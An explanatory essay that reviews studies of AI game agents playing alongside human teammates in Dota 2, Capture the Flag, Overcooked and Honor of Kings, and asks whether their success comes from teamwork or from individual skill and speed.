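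From April 18 to 21, anyone could play against the agents online in OpenAI Five Arena. Berner and colleagues report that the agents won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. They counted as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned, some of them right after choosing heroes. Without those, the agents won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

The Arena was meant to test whether unusual play could reliably beat the agents. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games, so 13 of the wins were by teams that had already won. The totals don't show whether those 13 came from one or two teams with a dependable method.

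The agents reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the about 250 typical of people. They also received all the visible information at every step, while a person has to click around the map to find it. Results from the OG match and the Arena can't show how much of the agents' success came from these advantages and how much came from good teamwork.

### People on the same team as OpenAI Five

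OpenAI also let people control some of the heroes on a team while its agents controlled the rest. It reported that the agents had "a rudimentary ability to be a teammate", although copies of the same network had controlled every hero in training. This surprised OpenAI, which had considered such a match in 2018 but assumed that the agents would need special training for it. Testers said they felt supported by the agents, learned from them and had fun.

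The commentator Sheever described how an AI teammate's hero died trying to help her, as if it trusted her to know what she was doing, "and then obviously I didn't". The sacrifice fits a mixing weight of 1, at which a hero receives only a fifth of the penalty for its own death. But it may also have been a failure of coordination, because the agent had learned to play with copies of itself, and a copy might have made better use of the help.

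The Arena also had a cooperative mode. Berner and colleagues thank 39,356 participants, but the 3,193 competitive teams of five can have had at most about 16,000 different members, so more than half of the participants probably played only in the cooperative mode. The published win rates cover only the competitive games, so the evidence about human teammates is mainly impressions.

### Why a strong agent can be a poor partner

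Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, suggest that teams of people and agents in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag may have done well because of the agents' individual ability rather than their coordination with people. They did not test this in either game, but they give a reason to doubt that agents that succeed against people will also play well with them.

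Their reason is that an unexpected mistake helps the agent when an opponent makes it and hurts the agent when a partner does. In one of their examples, an agent that expects a perfect opponent chooses a move that should earn it 3, but gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the other, an agent that expects a perfect partner chooses a move that should earn both of them 8, but they get 1 because the partner makes a mistake. By this argument, an agent could beat OG easily and still be a poor teammate for one of OG's players.

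Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Each delivery gave both players the same reward, and a small shaped reward for steps such as putting an onion in the pot faded to zero during training. Sixty people each played with one of three kinds of agent, trained by self-play, by population-based training, or with a model of human play learned from recorded games. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the other two.

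The researchers also describe how the other agents failed. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only one and stood waiting for soup from it while people filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents would only go round in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. People often learned to work around such habits. The same may have happened in Dota 2, which would make the agents seem better at cooperating than they were.

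Selfish incentives can't explain these failures, because the agents were ultimately trained on a fully shared reward. Sharing reward gives an agent a reason to help its partner, but the agent must still learn what its partner is likely to do. The kitchens are small and progress often depends on both players, whereas a Dota 2 hero can help a person by winning fights even if it mostly ignores the person's plans.

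### The Capture the Flag tournament

DeepMind recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games and divided them into groups of eight. After two practice games, each person played seven games with randomly chosen teammates and opponents, who could be people or either of two versions of the agent. Participants could not talk to each other and did not know which players were agents.

Jaderberg and colleagues report that two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than two humans. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and even then they had a 5% chance of winning. The researchers think this suggests that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates.

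A difference in individual skill would produce the same pattern. If teammates' ratings add up, as DeepMind assumed, a 5% chance of winning means the human was about 510 Elo points weaker than the agent they replaced. Two humans would then be about 1,020 points behind and win only 0.3% of their games. Replacing one of them with an agent would raise the chance to 5% without any special teamwork. A mixed pair that did better than its members' separate ratings predicted would be evidence of cooperation.

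DeepMind's article says that participants in a survey rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, but it gives no figures. Participants did not know which players were agents, so their opinions of machines can't have influenced the ratings much. But they may have rated any partner who captured a lot of flags highly, and the ban on talking may have made human partners seem less cooperative than usual. Futurism's *Pwning Your Friends* quotes Jaderberg as saying that defining teamwork is "not something I want to tackle".

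### Separating teamwork from speed and aim

The agents hit with 80% of their tag attempts, compared with 48% for people. The agents took an average of 258 milliseconds to try to tag a newly visible opponent, and people took 559. People were better at long range, where they made 17% of their tags and the agents made only 0.5%.

To measure how much these differences mattered, DeepMind handicapped trained agents in games against scripted bots. Agents with accuracy reduced to about the human level won less often, but still more often than people did. Slowing the agents' successful tags to an average of 375 milliseconds did not change their win rate, but slowing them to 448 milliseconds reduced it to 85%.

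DeepMind then trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Jaderberg and colleagues report that strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents and the humans made similar numbers of tags, but the agents captured, picked up and returned more flags. Fast reactions therefore explain only part of the agents' success. The rest could come from teamwork, or from finding routes and remembering the map. Jaderberg and colleagues don't specify who the human players' teammates were, so the 21% can't be compared directly with the earlier 5%.

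Two professional games testers also tried to find weaknesses in a pair of the original agents, and these two were allowed to talk to each other. After six hours of practice on one complex map, they could win consistently. They studied the agents' preferred routes, drew maps and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after 12 hours of practice.

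If a draw counts as half a win, the testers as a team were about 160 rating points behind the agents, far less than the 1,020 estimated for two tournament players. Professional skill, practice and conversation could each have narrowed the gap. The testers' success on the fixed map also shows that the agents played predictably enough for people to plan around them. The testers could change their strategy between games while the agents' networks stayed the same.

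### What training partners teach an agent

OpenAI Five trained with copies of itself, while the Capture the Flag agents trained with changing partners from a population of 30. Jaderberg has said that one agent in a fixed pair could become a freeloader and sit in a corner, which was a reason to pair agents at random. An agent with changing partners also can't rely on a habit that only one partner shares, so the Capture the Flag agents should be better prepared for strangers.

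The human matches can't confirm this, since the two games differ in almost everything else and neither company tested agents trained the other way. In Overcooked, population-based training produced no better partners for people than self-play did. Agents in a population copy one another and may end up with the same habits.

Training partners with different habits may still all pursue the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked in which onion soup earns reward most efficiently, but a person prefers to cook tomato soup. An agent trained with a varied population spoils the person's plan, because every partner it met had learned to cook onions. The Capture the Flag agents had different reward tables, so their partners' priorities varied somewhat, but selection favoured only priorities that helped win matches.

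Later studies therefore tried to make training partners differ more. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained with a deliberately varied set of conventions scored higher on average than an expert human partner, and the statistical evidence for this was modest (p = 0.045).

Varying the environment may help too. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a population of agents on many randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with that population as its partners. Seventy-three people each played with this agent and five others in random order. The new agent earned the highest scores, although four of the other agents had trained in the two test kitchens and it had not. People also found it more adaptable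 and less frustrating.

One of the rival agents had trained by self-play on varied kitchens, so comparing the new agent with it comes close to testing the effect of varied partners alone. But the new agent also had an extra training task, predicting what would happen next, which improved its play with other agents. The human test didn't separate the effects of these two changes.

Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier study found that self-play on varied kitchens was enough to produce good partners for people. This could help explain why OpenAI Five worked with people at all. OpenAI randomized the heroes and their equipment in training, so the agents had to handle many situations even though their teammates were always copies of themselves. DeepMind varied both the maps and the partners, an approach similar to the one that did best in 2026.

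### Communicating with human teammates

The later tests closest to OpenAI's used *Honor of Kings*, a five-on-five game similar to Dota 2. In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. The recruits played in mixed teams of people and agents against five standard agents, which already outplayed top human players individually.

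People played alongside either standard agents or agents that could exchange commands with them. A command specified a place to go and something to do there within about 20 seconds. Each agent had learned to choose the most valuable command available, whether its own or a person's. Agents could not communicate with each other in these tests.

| Human players on the team | Win rate with standard agents | Win rate with communicating agents |
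|---|---|---|
| One from the top 30% | 23% | 37% |
| One from the top 1% | 42% | 54% |
| Two from the top 1% | 26% | 39% |
| Three from the top 1% | 8% | 18% |

Five standard agents would win half their games against five others, so replacing one agent with a top human player lowered the team's win rate by 8 percentage points. If player ratings were additive, a second and a third top player would lower it to 34% and 28%, but the actual rates were 26% and 8%. People may have hurt their teams more than their individual skill would suggest, perhaps because they and the agents worked together poorly. Teams with more people played fewer matches, so their win rates are less certain.

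Communication raised the win rate by 10 to 14 points in every kind of team. This is better evidence of coordination than the Dota 2 or Capture the Flag matches, because the agents' basic playing ability stayed about the same. Agents that followed randomly chosen commands did worse than standard agents in every case, so exchanging commands didn't help automatically. The training reward combined individual and team reward, but the study didn't vary the balance between them.

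### Changing the reward for a human teammate

In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) changed the reward and tested the result with people. They asked 30 *Honor of Kings* players what they wanted from a match, and a high personal performance score received more votes than winning. The players also wanted to take part in more of the action, have more highlight moments and collect more resources.

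In tests with a simulated human, an agent trained with the human's success in these areas simply added to its reward followed its teammate throughout the game, and its team won far less often. This was a credit assignment problem, because the agent received reward for things the human would have achieved without it.

Gao and colleagues solved this problem by first estimating how well the human would do alongside the original agents, then rewarding the new agents only for improving on that estimate. This resembles counterfactual rewards for teams of agents, which subtract what the team would have achieved without a given member. The new agents also kept their original reward and played half of their training games without a simulated human, so that they would not lose their ability to win.

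Real players improved on all four personal goals with the new agents and preferred them as teammates. They won slightly less often:

| Players | Agents | Games won | Performance score | Resources collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | Original | 52% | 8.86 | 5.3 |
| Top 1% | New | 46.7% | 10.28 | 6.28 |
| Top 30% | Original | 34% | 7.44 | 4.98 |
| Top 30% | New | 30% | 9.1 | 5.8 |

Each player played 20 matches. If the matches were split evenly between the two kinds of agent, each win rate comes from 150 matches, and differences of 4 or 5 points could easily be due to chance. But the new agents also won slightly less often in 10,000 simulated games, so the drop in win rate is probably real.

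In one recorded scene, an original agent competed with its human teammate for a monster's resources, while a new agent left them to the human. The original agent may well have seemed selfish to the human, but teams whose agents gave more to the human did not win more games. People's ratings of an agent as a teammate are therefore an unreliable measure of how selfishly it plays, because people also care about their own part in the game.
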